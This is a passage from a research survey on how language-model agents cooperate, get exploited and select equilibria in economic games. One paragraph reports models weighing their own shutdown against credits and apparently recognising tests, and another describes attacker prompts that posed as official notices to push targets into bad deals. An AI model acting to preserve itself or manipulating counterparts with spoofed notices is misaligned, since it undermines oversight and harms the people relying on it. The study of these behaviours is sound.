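Scripted partners let researchers calculate the best response exactly. If five partners always contribute 0, the target is out of reach, and if they always contribute 4, the group reaches it without help. Either way, the model should contribute nothing. If the partners always contribute 2, the model should contribute nothing when the risk is below 50% and exactly 20 when it is above 50%.

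In the 500 games with partners who always contributed 0 or always contributed 4, the models contributed something every time. Across all 1,000 scripted games, they played exactly optimally in only 186, and they contributed 20 in each of those. The models therefore played optimally only when an equal share happened to be the best response.

This comparison is a little harsh, because the models didn't know that their partners were following scripts and might have contributed early on to see how they would respond. It is fairer to look at what they contributed once nothing could change the outcome:

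| Units contributed after the outcome was certain | Partners always contribute 0 | Partners always contribute 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Claude, Gemini and Luna almost always stopped contributing, while Qwen and Grok kept contributing. Arithmetic errors may partly explain this, since the prompt listed past contributions but not their total.

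Every model except Grok adjusted its contributions to what its partners did, but hardly at all to the level of risk. When partners always gave 0, 2 or 4, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in these four models' contributions. Risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%, compared with 50% for a player that always chose the best response. Grok's behaviour depended mostly on its own first move. It opened with 4 in about half its games and usually kept repeating its opening contribution.

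### Which models spread by imitation

Huynh and colleagues also used the Fermi rule to work out which models would spread if users copied whichever earned more. The answer depended on population size.

In a population of six, which forms a single group, imitation favoured the smallest contributor, usually Qwen. At 90% risk, the selected populations reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if each model was equally likely to be chosen. (Both figures are averages of the models' success rates in self-play, because the analysis assumes that one model nearly always fills the whole population.)

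In a population of 30 that forms groups at random, Gemini took over almost completely at 50% and 90% risk. At 90% risk, a group of one Qwen player and five Gemini players often misses the target, so the Qwen player earns 9.5 on average and the Gemini players 9.2. Qwen is therefore ahead when these six are the whole population. In a population of 30, most Gemini players are in other groups and earn 20, which raises the Gemini average to about 18.1, far above Qwen's. Gemini is already the favourite at 90% risk in a population of seven. At 10% risk, Qwen wins in populations of six and 30, because missing the target lowers the expected payoff only slightly.

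Each winner stayed on top in at least 93% of 1,000 bootstrap resamples. Weak selection changed the result for the population of six, where no model had more than 34% of the long-run share and Luna narrowly led at 50% and 90% risk. Gemini still led at those risk levels in the population of 30.

Removing a candidate changed the winner only when that candidate was the winner, and Luna then took its place. However, the conclusion that imitation in a small population harms the group depends on whether Qwen is included. At 50% risk with Qwen included, the selected populations of six earned 66% of the best possible payoff, compared with 73% under random choice. Without Qwen, they earned 93%, compared with 78% under random choice, so imitation helped.

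The prompt could matter just as much. When the researchers deleted the hint that the target came to 2 units per player per round, Qwen's average contribution rose from about 18 to 35 units. Qwen won in the population of six by contributing slightly less than the others, so it would be unlikely to win without the hint. The selection results therefore apply to these five models with the original prompt, but the lesson about population size is probably more robust.

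### Concern for others or an expected return

When the risk in this game is high, contributing can benefit both the player and the group, so a player might contribute out of concern for others or out of self-interest. Perrault and Wilder tried to separate these motives in three more capable models. Each model chose between packages of tasks that paid credits to itself and to another agent, and any agent that couldn't cover its running costs would be shut down.

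GPT Sol 5.6 gave more when future partners would see its record, which suggests that reputation was part of its motive. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every partner, and making its record visible generally made little difference. Perrault and Wilder therefore conclude that its cooperation mostly didn't depend on expected rewards.

The results for Sol also show how sensitive such tests are to wording. Sol usually accepted its own shutdown if its "continuation" would receive 10,000 credits, but almost never if its "fork" would, although the prompts described the two otherwise identically. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as concern that depends on how close the other agent seems, but it could equally be a reaction to one word. They also say that current models don't seem to have very stable dispositions in this area and may recognise the environment as a test. A third model, GLM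 5.3, referred to an evaluation or simulation in 19% of its responses under the standard conditions.

### What to call cooperative

An analyst who knew why an agent gave would still have to decide how cooperative to call it. The simplest definition is *unconditional giving*, which counts what an agent contributes whatever its partners do. It is easy to measure and gives high scores to agents that others can rely on. All-Qwen groups never reached the target at 10%, 50% or 90% risk, but groups with Grok in place of one Qwen player reached it in 25 of 30 games. However, this definition also makes Grok the most cooperative of the five models, even though most of what it lost in self-play went into a pool that was already full and helped nobody.

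*Conditional cooperation* means cooperating with those who cooperate. Its main advantage is that it can survive among exploiters. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), players could read one another's strategies before deciding whether to share, and strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters consistently did best. Conditional cooperation also resembles how people behave. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that a simple model of a conditional cooperator reproduced the decline in contributions seen in human public goods games, while ten of eleven language models did not.

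Conditional cooperation can be destructive when a group needs to reach a threshold. Suppose one player in the collective-risk game contributes nothing at 90% risk. If the other five stop contributing in response, each can expect at most 4 units. If they each contribute 24, they reach the target and keep 16. Conditional cooperation is also hard to recognise. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) notes that telling even simple strategies apart takes a long run of observations, and a ten-round game may never include the defection that would separate R from A.

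The third definition is *raising joint welfare*. It gives the right result when giving is wasteful. At 10% risk, six players who share the cost equally keep 120 units in total, while six who contribute nothing can expect 216. But joint welfare depends on everyone in the group. Five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, though the Gemini players contributed about as much as they did in their own groups, which never failed. Welfare is also hard to compare across players, as the bargaining games showed. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) avoids this comparison by classifying strategies as cooperative or not in advance and counting how many agents play cooperative ones. That works when the classification is obvious, but a list that classified contributing as cooperative would give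 agents credit for waste at 10% risk.

Joint welfare seems the best goal of the three definitions, provided the analyst measures how much welfare changes when the agent replaces another in the same group. Conditional cooperation is better seen as one way to protect that welfare from exploiters. Researchers should state which definition they use, because Grok ranks first of the five models by giving but last by the payoff its groups achieve in self-play.

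A payoff table can settle only some of these questions. At 90% risk, Gemini earns 20 in self-play, the same as an agent that calculates what is best for the group. A second table at 10% risk would distinguish them, because Gemini would still earn 20 while the other agent would earn 36. But no set of payoffs can distinguish concern for others from obedience if both lead to the same contributions at every level of risk. To tell them apart, the analyst has to change the prompt, and since the prompt is part of the agent, the new results belong in a new row. Judging whether a model is cooperative then means measuring how much its rows differ between prompts.

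## Measuring how far an agent can be exploited

An agent that keeps giving whatever its partners do may be expensive to deploy, because sooner or later somebody will notice. For games like poker and chess, researchers have a standard way to calculate how expensive. In a two-player zero-sum game, the *value* v* is what a player can expect when both sides play perfectly. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, compare this with what a strategy π earns against its worst possible opponent, b(π):

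$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every throw to an opponent who always chooses paper, so its exploitability is 1. A player who picks each move with equal probability has an exploitability of 0. One number is enough here because the opponent gains whatever the player loses.

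### Two numbers for mixed-motive games

In a mixed-motive game, a partner can hurt an agent without gaining anything. When H (always defects) meets R (tit-for-tat), R earns 0.9 a round instead of the 3 it earns in self-play. But H earns only 1.4, and it would have earned 3 by cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, describe exploitation as a partner earning more at the agent's expense. That description has two parts, so measuring it takes two numbers:

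$$G(s) = \max_{t}\, u(t,s) - u(s,s), \qquad L(s) = u(s,s) - u(s,t^*)$$

Here *t* ranges over the strategies available to the partner, and *t*\* is the one that earns the partner the most. *G* is how much the partner gains by playing *t*\* instead of copying the agent, and *L* is how much the agent loses as a result.

| Program | Self-play payoff | Partner's gain, agent's loss (R, A and H available) | Partner's gain, agent's loss (E added) |
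|---|---|---|---|
| **R** (tit-for-tat) | 3 | 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.3 |
| **A** (always cooperates) | 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **H** (always defects) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Once H is available, A loses 3 and its partner gains 2. R can also be exploited, but the analyst only sees this after adding E, which defects in the last round.

H scores zero on both measures and cooperates with nobody, and the two facts are connected. The partner's gain is the regret of self-play, as Wellman and colleagues define regret, so it is zero only when everybody playing the same program is an equilibrium. If a deterministic program cooperates with its own copy in any of the ten rounds, the partner's gain is at least 0.2 a round. The partner can play as the copy would until the last round in which the copies cooperate, then defect in that round and every later one. This gains 2 points in that round and loses nothing afterwards,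 because the two copies would have defected in the later rounds anyway. Against R, the gain is exactly 0.2, the lowest possible for a deterministic program that ever cooperates with its copy.

A developer who minimised only exploitability would therefore get an agent like H. The two numbers can only be interpreted alongside the self-play payoff, which is 3 for R and 1 for H.

The exploiter's gain and the exploited agent's loss can also be very different sizes. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, built a game in which two players divide ten coins each round. The coins are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other, depending on privately dealt hands. The players exchange messages and then claim coins. If their claims add up to more than ten, they split the coins in proportion to those claims. Agents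 trained to maximise the total payoff earned 49.9 points each per round in self-play. When they met agents trained to maximise only their own payoff, they earned 17.5 and the greedy partners earned 50.6. Compared with the self-play score, the partners gained 0.7 and the agents lost 32.4, largely because the greedy partners also claimed coins worth little to them.

A third kind of agent, trained to cooperate conditionally, earned 41.6 in self-play. Against greedy partners, it earned 26.2 and they earned 30.0. The greedy partners would have earned more by behaving as the agent did, so its loss of 15.4 does not by itself show that it is easy to exploit.

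### What a search can miss

The maximum in the formula covers every strategy the partner could use, but an analyst can try only some of them, so the measured gain is a lower bound on the true gain. The agent's measured loss may not be a lower bound on its true loss. If H were the only strategy tried against R, R's measured loss would be 2.1. Adding E would reduce it to 0.3, because E is a better response for the partner and does R less harm.

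Timbers and colleagues measured how much of a player's exploitability two search methods could find. They used a simplified version of Texas hold'em and weak players whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. Against a player that always calls, their learned search found 69% of it, while an older method based on poker heuristics found 99%. Against a player that acts at random, the learned search found 99% and the older method 65%. Neither search was consistently better, so it is sensible to run more than one and report the highest result.

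Noise can also make an agent look more exploitable than it is. Suppose an analyst tries 60 counter-strategies whose true average gain is zero, playing 20 matches with each, and the gain per round has a standard deviation of 0.5 between matches. The best of the 60 will appear to gain about 0.26 a round by luck, which is more than E really gains against R. The analyst can correct for this by playing the best one again in fresh matches and reporting only those results.

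The amount of searching needed to exploit an agent is also informative. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure weakness and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable under the formula, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. A developer would care a great deal about the difference, which a plot of the partner's gain against the number of strategies tried would show.

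### Scripts and exhaustive search

Scripted partners are the easiest probes to run. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* uses two to four scripts suited to each kind of game, such as one that bids at equilibrium in auctions. Scripts can be surprisingly effective, as the rigid "Tough" bargainer was against the Sonnet agents, but they reveal only the weaknesses their author thought of.

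A hostile partner can find a weakness and fail to exploit it. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a script called Prober, which defects once to see how its partner reacts. As the paper describes it, Prober switches to tit-for-tat if the partner keeps cooperating. Against A, it would therefore defect once and then cooperate for the rest of the match. Prober would gain 0.2 a round and A would lose 0.3, the same figures as for R against E. An analyst who used Prober as the only hostile partner would conclude that unconditional cooperation is about as safe as tit-for-tat.

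Exact enumeration has no such blind spots, but it works only for small games. Against a deterministic program in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a partner has 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences of moves, and a computer can try them all instantly. This confirms that no strategy scores higher against R than E does. A language model may choose differently each time, so the analyst would have to estimate how often it cooperates after every possible history of both players' moves. There are 349,525 such histories, and querying the model 20 times for each would take about 7 million queries. If the players can also send messages, there are far too many histories to list.

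When enumeration is possible, there is little reason to use another method. For a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues calculated an exact best response in 30 millionths of a second, while learning an approximate one took 150 seconds.

### Training an opponent

In larger games, the analyst can freeze the agent and use reinforcement learning to train an opponent against it. Piche and colleagues did this in the coin game, training a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. They found a similar pattern against GPT-5 nano, though they ran that experiment only once. Their conditionally cooperative agents were much harder to exploit. An opponent trained against them learned to cooperate because no other strategy it found earned a higher reward.

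Training an opponent to exploit an agent can reveal tactics that nobody would have scripted. The method's main weakness is that an opponent that never wins has nothing to learn from. Timbers and colleagues trained opponents against successive versions of a chess program and found an exploit for the version saved after 50,000 training steps, but none for versions saved after 100,000 or more. They suspect that the opponents never won a game against the later versions, which may therefore still have had weaknesses. The same doubt applies to *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), in which trained opponents won about 1 unit a round from an early version of a Liar's Poker program but only about 0.25 from later ones. The program had probably improved, but the figures alone can't rule out that the opponents had reached their own limits.

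Training also takes a lot of computation. In chess and Go, Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day. Each training game is slower still when the target is a language model, because it has to generate text at each move.

### Language models as attackers

A language model can search for a more profitable opponent without any training, by rewriting the opponent's instructions and keeping the versions that earn the most. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, used GPT-5.2 as the opponent in four economic games. In each of five rounds, the search generated three variants of every surviving prompt and kept the four most profitable. The researchers then tested the best prompt in 20 new games.

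In one of the games, two players split 100 units, and each loses 30 if they agree, so an agreement leaves 40 to share. Before the search, the opponent averaged between 20 and 22 against each of the six target models, which is about an even split. Afterwards it averaged between 39 and 65. Anything above 40 means the target would have done better to refuse.

GPT-5.2 was the most resistant target as measured by its opponent's average of 39.1, but that figure is misleading because GPT-5.2 itself averaged −13.1. The two averages add up to 26, whereas every agreement leaves the two players with 40 in total. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have refused about a third of the time and lost an average of about 20 units when it agreed. A test with a standard opponent would not have revealed these refusals or losses.

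The attacker can also write its strategy as a program, as in *Code-Space Response Oracles*. In each of the 20 rounds of the best-response loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the rules and either the code or a summary of the programs in the current equilibrium, and writes a program to beat them. The paper compares three ways of writing each program: a single attempt, up to ten revisions if the program was losing, and AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search that mutates many programs in parallel.

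One benchmark tests agents in rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws against 43 programs from old competitions. It gives each agent three scores: the average number of points it won, its worst loss to any of the 43 programs, and the average minus that loss.

| Player | Average points won | Worst loss to a bot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
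| Code, up to ten revisions | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Code, single attempt | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Code, single attempt, told nothing about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B, choosing every move | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, choosing every move | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Neural networks from reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |

An average score reveals little about how exploitable an agent is. The programs in the fourth row won about as much as the others on average, but one bot beat them by 614 points out of a possible 1,000.

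The paper uses "exploitability" to mean an agent's worst loss against a fixed list of bots, for both the generated programs and the language models. This is a limited measure, because the bots were written decades earlier to beat other programs. In the matches that Gemma lost by 67 points, its opponent was a general-purpose bot called predbot, and a program designed around Gemma's habits could presumably win by much more. The paper reports that programs with revisions were less exploitable than the Gemma agents, but this depends on how much the code-writing model saw of its opponents. Only three of the seven versions that revised their programs had a smaller worst loss than Gemma 3 27B.

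The paper's poker results have a similar limitation. The evolutionary programs lost only 4.4 points on average in their worst match-up, but they faced just three opponents, and the one that beat them played an equilibrium strategy. Equilibrium players are good at avoiding losses but often poor at exploiting opponents' weaknesses. In the same poker game, Timbers and colleagues found that an equilibrium player won only 30% of what a perfect opponent could have won from a weak player.

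The approach would still suit language models well if somebody applied it to them directly. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, testing a first program and ten revisions in 20 matches each would take 2,200 queries to the target, compared with 7 million for enumeration. A developer could also read the winning program to see what the weakness was. The main risk is missing the weakness of a target that can be fooled only through conversation, since a program that just chooses moves can't mislead the target about the rules.

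### Agents that cannot randomise

Some exploits need no search at all. When interests conflict, a player often has to be unpredictable, and language models are bad at this. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked Gemini models to guard four servers by choosing one to inspect. The prompt told them to choose each server with equal probability, and the researchers repeated it in 1,024 separate calls. An attacker who has watched the inspections attacks the server that the model checks least, and succeeds with probability

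$$1 - \min_i p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inspections that server *i* receives. Perfect randomising would hold the attacker to 75%. Against Gemini 3 Flash the attacker would succeed 96.6% of the time, and against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash 99.9%, which means that these two inspected one of the servers about once in a thousand calls. Chance can't explain this. In a sample of that size, a perfect randomiser would score about 76.6%, because one server always comes out slightly below a quarter.

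The models had the right strategy but failed to carry it out. *Failure to Mix* (2025) likewise found that models could work out the correct probabilities in a matching game but did not follow them. Gu and colleagues found that raising the temperature did not solve the problem. Showing a model its earlier choices brought the overall frequencies close to the target, but the model then tended to avoid its previous choice, which an observant opponent could also exploit. Supplying a random number in the prompt worked well. Letting the model run code worked only if the code set a fresh seed, since otherwise it produced the same numbers every time. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reports better results against ten strong rock-paper-scissors bots when the model is prompted to write a random string and derive its choice from it.

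Better randomising doesn't help an agent that chooses the wrong probabilities. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six recent models in games like this one:

| Row's prize, Column's prize | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| **Bottom** | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

At equilibrium, Row plays Top exactly half the time, so that Column can't profit from guessing, and Column plays Left one time in eight. Row then expects $18.75 and Column $15. But Top offers a chance at the tempting $80 prize, and with reasoning switched on the models chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time, much as people do. If Row always plays Top, Column can play Right and earn $20, which is $5 more than at equilibrium, while Row gets $10, which is $8.75 less. When Foster gave the models a random number generator, they became much better at following probabilities specified in the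 prompt, but most remained exploitable in the game.

An average over prompts can hide this kind of predictability. When the largest prize was only twice the smallest, Row had no reason to prefer either option. Foster listed each option first equally often, and the model Gemma 4 chose the first-listed option in all 1,440 replies, so it chose Top half the time overall. The replies covered versions of the game with smallest prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000.

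Predictability can also be a strength. Lerer and Peysakhovich argue that one advantage of tit-for-tat is that a partner can easily understand it and see that it benefits from cooperating. Since predictability can make an agent a good partner even though it undermines a security patrol, testing how well an agent randomises gives little evidence of how exploitable it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

### What an exploit reveals about the agent

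A successful exploit could mean that the agent is generous, that it made a mistake, or that the test is flawed. The last possibility is worth checking first. Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that beat a strong Go program, then found that it won through a quirk of computer scoring. Human players would have removed the dead stones from the final board and awarded the game to the program. Replaying the exploit under the scoring rules that people use would show whether any weakness remained.

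Some of the exploits that Wang and colleagues found are harder to classify because the opponent's messages posed as official notices from whoever was running the test. A model that already suspects it is being tested has some reason to believe such a notice, so these exploits partly reflect a flaw in the test. But a dishonest trader could also send an official-looking message, so the result shouldn't be dismissed. An analyst could label every message as coming from the other player and run the search again. Any remaining gain would be a better guide to how the agent would do in a real market.

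It is easier to tell generosity from error if we ask how much more the agent could have earned by responding differently to the same partner. When A meets H, A earns 0 and H earns 5. If A defected, both would earn 1. A therefore gives up 1 point a round to give H 4 more, and an agent that cared about its partner even a quarter as much as itself might do that deliberately. In the bargaining game, GPT-OSS-120B lost 25 units by agreeing while its opponent gained 65. A moderately altruistic agent could have accepted that deal too, so we can't tell from the payoffs alone whether either agent was being generous or made a mistake.

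The model's other behaviour suggests that it accepted these deals in error, not out of generosity. The prompt told it to maximise its own payoff, and it got about half the surplus when the opponent bargained normally. It accepted terrible deals only after the search had found messages that misled or pressured it. Making the same offers without the messages would test this directly, since a generous agent should still accept them. The coin game offers similar evidence, because the trained opponent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with it.

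Wang and colleagues also had each target model summarise its worst games as a short list of rules, which they added to its prompt. Against the same opponents, GPT-OSS-120B's average score rose from −25 to 7, and all six models ended up above zero. This suggests that most of the loss came from mistakes, although rules written after a series of bad deals may also make an agent less generous. The models still averaged between 1.6 and 9.3, short of the 20 that an even split would give them. Refusals, which score zero, may explain part of that gap. The rest could come from a tendency to concede that the rules did not remove.

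## Which equilibrium do agents reach?

Agents that are hard to exploit can still do badly if they settle on the wrong equilibrium. Researchers use the term *equilibrium selection* for three things: what agents play when they meet, what a population reaches as users switch to agents that earn more, and what a solver returns when a payoff table has several equilibria.

Different kinds of equilibrium selection can give different answers for the same game. When Tewolde and colleagues had six language models play a stag hunt once, the models averaged 3.67 points. When the researchers simulated users switching to higher-earning models, the average rose to 5.00, apparently the payoff for hunting stag together. A maximum-entropy solver would return the mixed equilibrium, which has a lower payoff. A claim that some agents "reach the cooperative equilibrium" therefore means little unless the writer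 specifies the kind of selection.

### Payoff dominance, risk dominance and focal points

The standard criteria come from a 1988 book by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if every player earns more there than at any other equilibrium. Risk dominance, which favoured the hare in the earlier stag hunt, takes account of what it costs to be wrong about the partner. Suppose two players choose X or Y and both want to match. Let *a* be the payoff when both choose X and *d* the payoff when both choose Y. A player who chooses X against Y gets *b*, and one who chooses Y against X gets *c*. Choosing X is then better only if the partner will choose X with probability above

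$$p^* = \frac{d-b}{(a-c)+(d-b)}$$

X is risk-dominant if this threshold is below 1/2, and Y is risk-dominant if it is above 1/2.

The threshold can be very high. In a game from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), two agents share the credit for a task, and each can either make a query, which carries a penalty, or work locally. Both earn 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if neither does, but an agent that queries alone loses 0.10 while its partner gets 0.50. An agent should therefore query only if it is more than 90% sure that its partner will. In the earlier stag hunt, the threshold was 75%.

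Theorists disagree about which criterion applies because they make different assumptions about the players. Michihiro Kandori and colleagues found in 1993 that persistent small shocks lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run, according to *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a study of language models that coordinate using corrupted information. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026), the outcome depends on the players' attitude to risk. One example has payoffs *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 2 and *d* = 3, which give a threshold of 60%. Sufficiently risk-averse populations settle on Y and sufficiently risk-seeking ones on X. In Kuhle's *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2026), players observe noisy signs of each other's preparations before they act. As these signs become easier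 to obtain and more precise, players almost always reach the payoff-dominant outcome, even if the other equilibrium is risk-dominant.

Sometimes payoffs don't help players choose between equilibria. If two people win a prize for naming the same whole number from 1 to 100, the game has a hundred equally good equilibria. People often choose 1, 50 or 100, which stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices *focal points*.

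### What language models play in a stag hunt

Tewolde and colleagues used the stag hunt as a check on their main experiments. They replaced the names of the actions with neutral labels to prevent models from choosing "stag" just because they recognised the word. Each model assigned a probability to each action, and the researchers sampled its move from those probabilities.

| Model | Average payoff in the one-shot stag hunt |
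|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 4.31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 3.97 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.42 |
| GPT-4o | 3.25 |

The researchers report that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to find the better equilibrium. The averages in the table have errors of 0.1 to 0.3, so the order of the models in the middle is uncertain. A model can also score badly in two different ways, by hunting hare or by hunting stag alone, and the averages don't distinguish them. How often each model chose stag would be a better measure of what it tends to do.

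GPT-4o's habit of randomising may have hurt it here. In other games in the study, it sometimes recognised that one action was best whatever the other player did, but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". Being unpredictable would help a player guarding a server against an attacker, but two hunters who want to match each other's choices should be as predictable as possible.

### Coordinating without communication

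In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which the players can't communicate. They took 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The three instructions were to simply pick an answer, to guess what a random partner would pick, and to try to choose the same answer as the partner. The main analysis used seven open-weight models, with 90 runs per question and the answers in varying order.

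The researchers measured success with the *coordination index*, the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. If $n_j$ of *n* players choose answer *j*, the index is

$$CI = \sum_j \frac{n_j(n_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If ten players choose among four options, and six pick one while four pick another, the index is (30 + 12)/90, or 0.47, compared with 0.25 for random choices. Multiplying the index by the number of options normalises it, so that random choice scores 1 and this group scores 1.87.

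The models matched one another more often than people did when told to pick an answer. Their lead narrowed when the instruction was to guess or coordinate; they remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. The models' lead in picking is weak evidence of social skill, since nobody was trying to match. Language models give less varied answers than people, whose tastes differ, and Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family matched especially often for this reason. The improvement from "pick" to "coordinate" would better measure whether an agent can anticipate its partner.

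More reasoning did not help. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B often wrote elaborate arguments and then chose the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled, so a partner that saw a different order would choose something else. On the Nottingham questions, the models also favoured central options, while people used a wider range of cues. Asking the models for the answer most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to human level or above, but asking for the most salient answer made little difference. Two companies' agents that coordinate well in a test could therefore stop doing so if one line of a prompt changed.

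The same study included a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players on a nine-by-nine board each assign every disk to themselves or the other player. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, each loses 20% of it. With *k* disks there are 2^k equilibria, one for each way of dividing the disks between the players. For a disk worth 10, claiming it has the higher expected payoff if the other player concedes it with probability above 1/7, so two players who look only at the payoffs will often both claim it. Giving each disk to the nearer player is an obvious way to avoid this.

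Aharon and colleagues matched two models with recorded human choices. With the basic prompt, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B both averaged 28.5 points, but the human players averaged 18.8 against the smaller model and 32.0 against the larger one. Measuring only the models' payoffs would have hidden nearly all of the larger model's advantage.

### What happens when users switch to better-paid agents

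The main experiments in *CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, concern games where the good outcome isn't an equilibrium until the researchers change the rules. They used four social dilemmas:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the lower seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Undercutting by 1 pays until both reach 2.
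- In the public goods game, three players each contribute or keep 1 unit. The researchers multiply contributions by 1.5 and divide them equally, so a contributor gets back only 0.5.
- The trust game is the one described earlier, with an investor and a trustee.

The six models, each told to maximise its own points, then played these games under four kinds of mechanism. With *repetition*, they had an 80% chance of meeting the same partners again after each round and saw the last three rounds. With *reputation*, they changed partners every round but saw the new partner's record, and in one version also the records of that partner's past partners. With *mediation*, they could delegate their decision to a third party with a public plan, such as cooperating if everybody delegates and defecting otherwise. With *contracts*, they could agree on payments that depended on what each player did. The models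 themselves wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts, and voted on which to use.

Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 means everybody defects and 1 means everybody cooperates, and then simulated users switching models. All six models started with equal shares. At each of 1,000 steps, the share $x_i$ of model *i*, whose payoff against the current population was $u_i$, became

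$$x_i' = \frac{x_i e^{0.1u_i}}{\sum_j x_j e^{0.1u_j}}$$

This is a step-by-step form of replicator dynamics. It doesn't cover reputation, for which there is no meta-game.

| Mechanism | Dilemmas: payoff with equal shares | Dilemmas: payoff after switching | Stag hunt: average points with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 3.67 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 4.79 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – | 4.96 |
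| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – | 4.89 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 4.71 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 4.33 |

Without a mechanism, the few remaining cooperators lost their users. With repetition, mediation or contracts, users switched to cooperators instead. The average payoff rose most where the original population did badly. In the repeated traveller's dilemma, for example, it rose from 3.08 to the maximum of 5.00.

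Reputation nearly solved the stag hunt but did little for the dilemmas. A hunter only needs to know whether the partner is likely to hunt stag, and a record of past choices shows that. In a dilemma, players must also reward good records, but the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Contracts were the most effective mechanism in the dilemmas, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did poorly with them in the stag hunt. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

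The figures after switching are better evidence about the overall level of cooperation than about which model wins. If one model stays 0.1 points ahead of another for all 1,000 steps, its share relative to the other's grows by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. With only three repetitions per combination, a 0.1-point lead could easily be noise. But if several models cooperate with one another, the population cooperates whichever of them wins.

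A more serious limitation, which Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge, is that universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. Suppose players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can choose only tit-for-tat or always defecting. With an 80% chance of another round, tit-for-tat averages 2 against itself and 0.8 against a defector, while a defector averages 1.4 against tit-for-tat and 1 against another defector. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads only if it starts with more than a quarter of the population. The simulation started from equal shares, so it didn't test what happens below that threshold. It also didn't include a scripted defector among the six models, so it didn't test whether one could spread.

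### Evolution in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) began a separate line of research into whether users would switch towards cooperative or aggressive instructions. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, they asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, 25 of each, and turned the descriptions into Python programs. The programs played 1,000-round matches with the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

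The researchers then simulated populations with a *Moran process*, a standard model of selection in small populations. Each of twelve players has an attitude and draws a random strategy with that attitude for every match. After everyone has played everyone else, the simulation selects one player with probability proportional to its total payoff, and a randomly chosen player adopts the selected player's attitude. This repeats until all twelve have the same attitude.

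Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) extended the experiment in May to four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In August, Zúñiga Bolívar's *Not a Monolith* (2026) applied it to four Chinese models. The ranges below cover all combinations of model and prompt style:

| | Willis and colleagues, 2025 | Zúñiga Bolívar, May 2026 | Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
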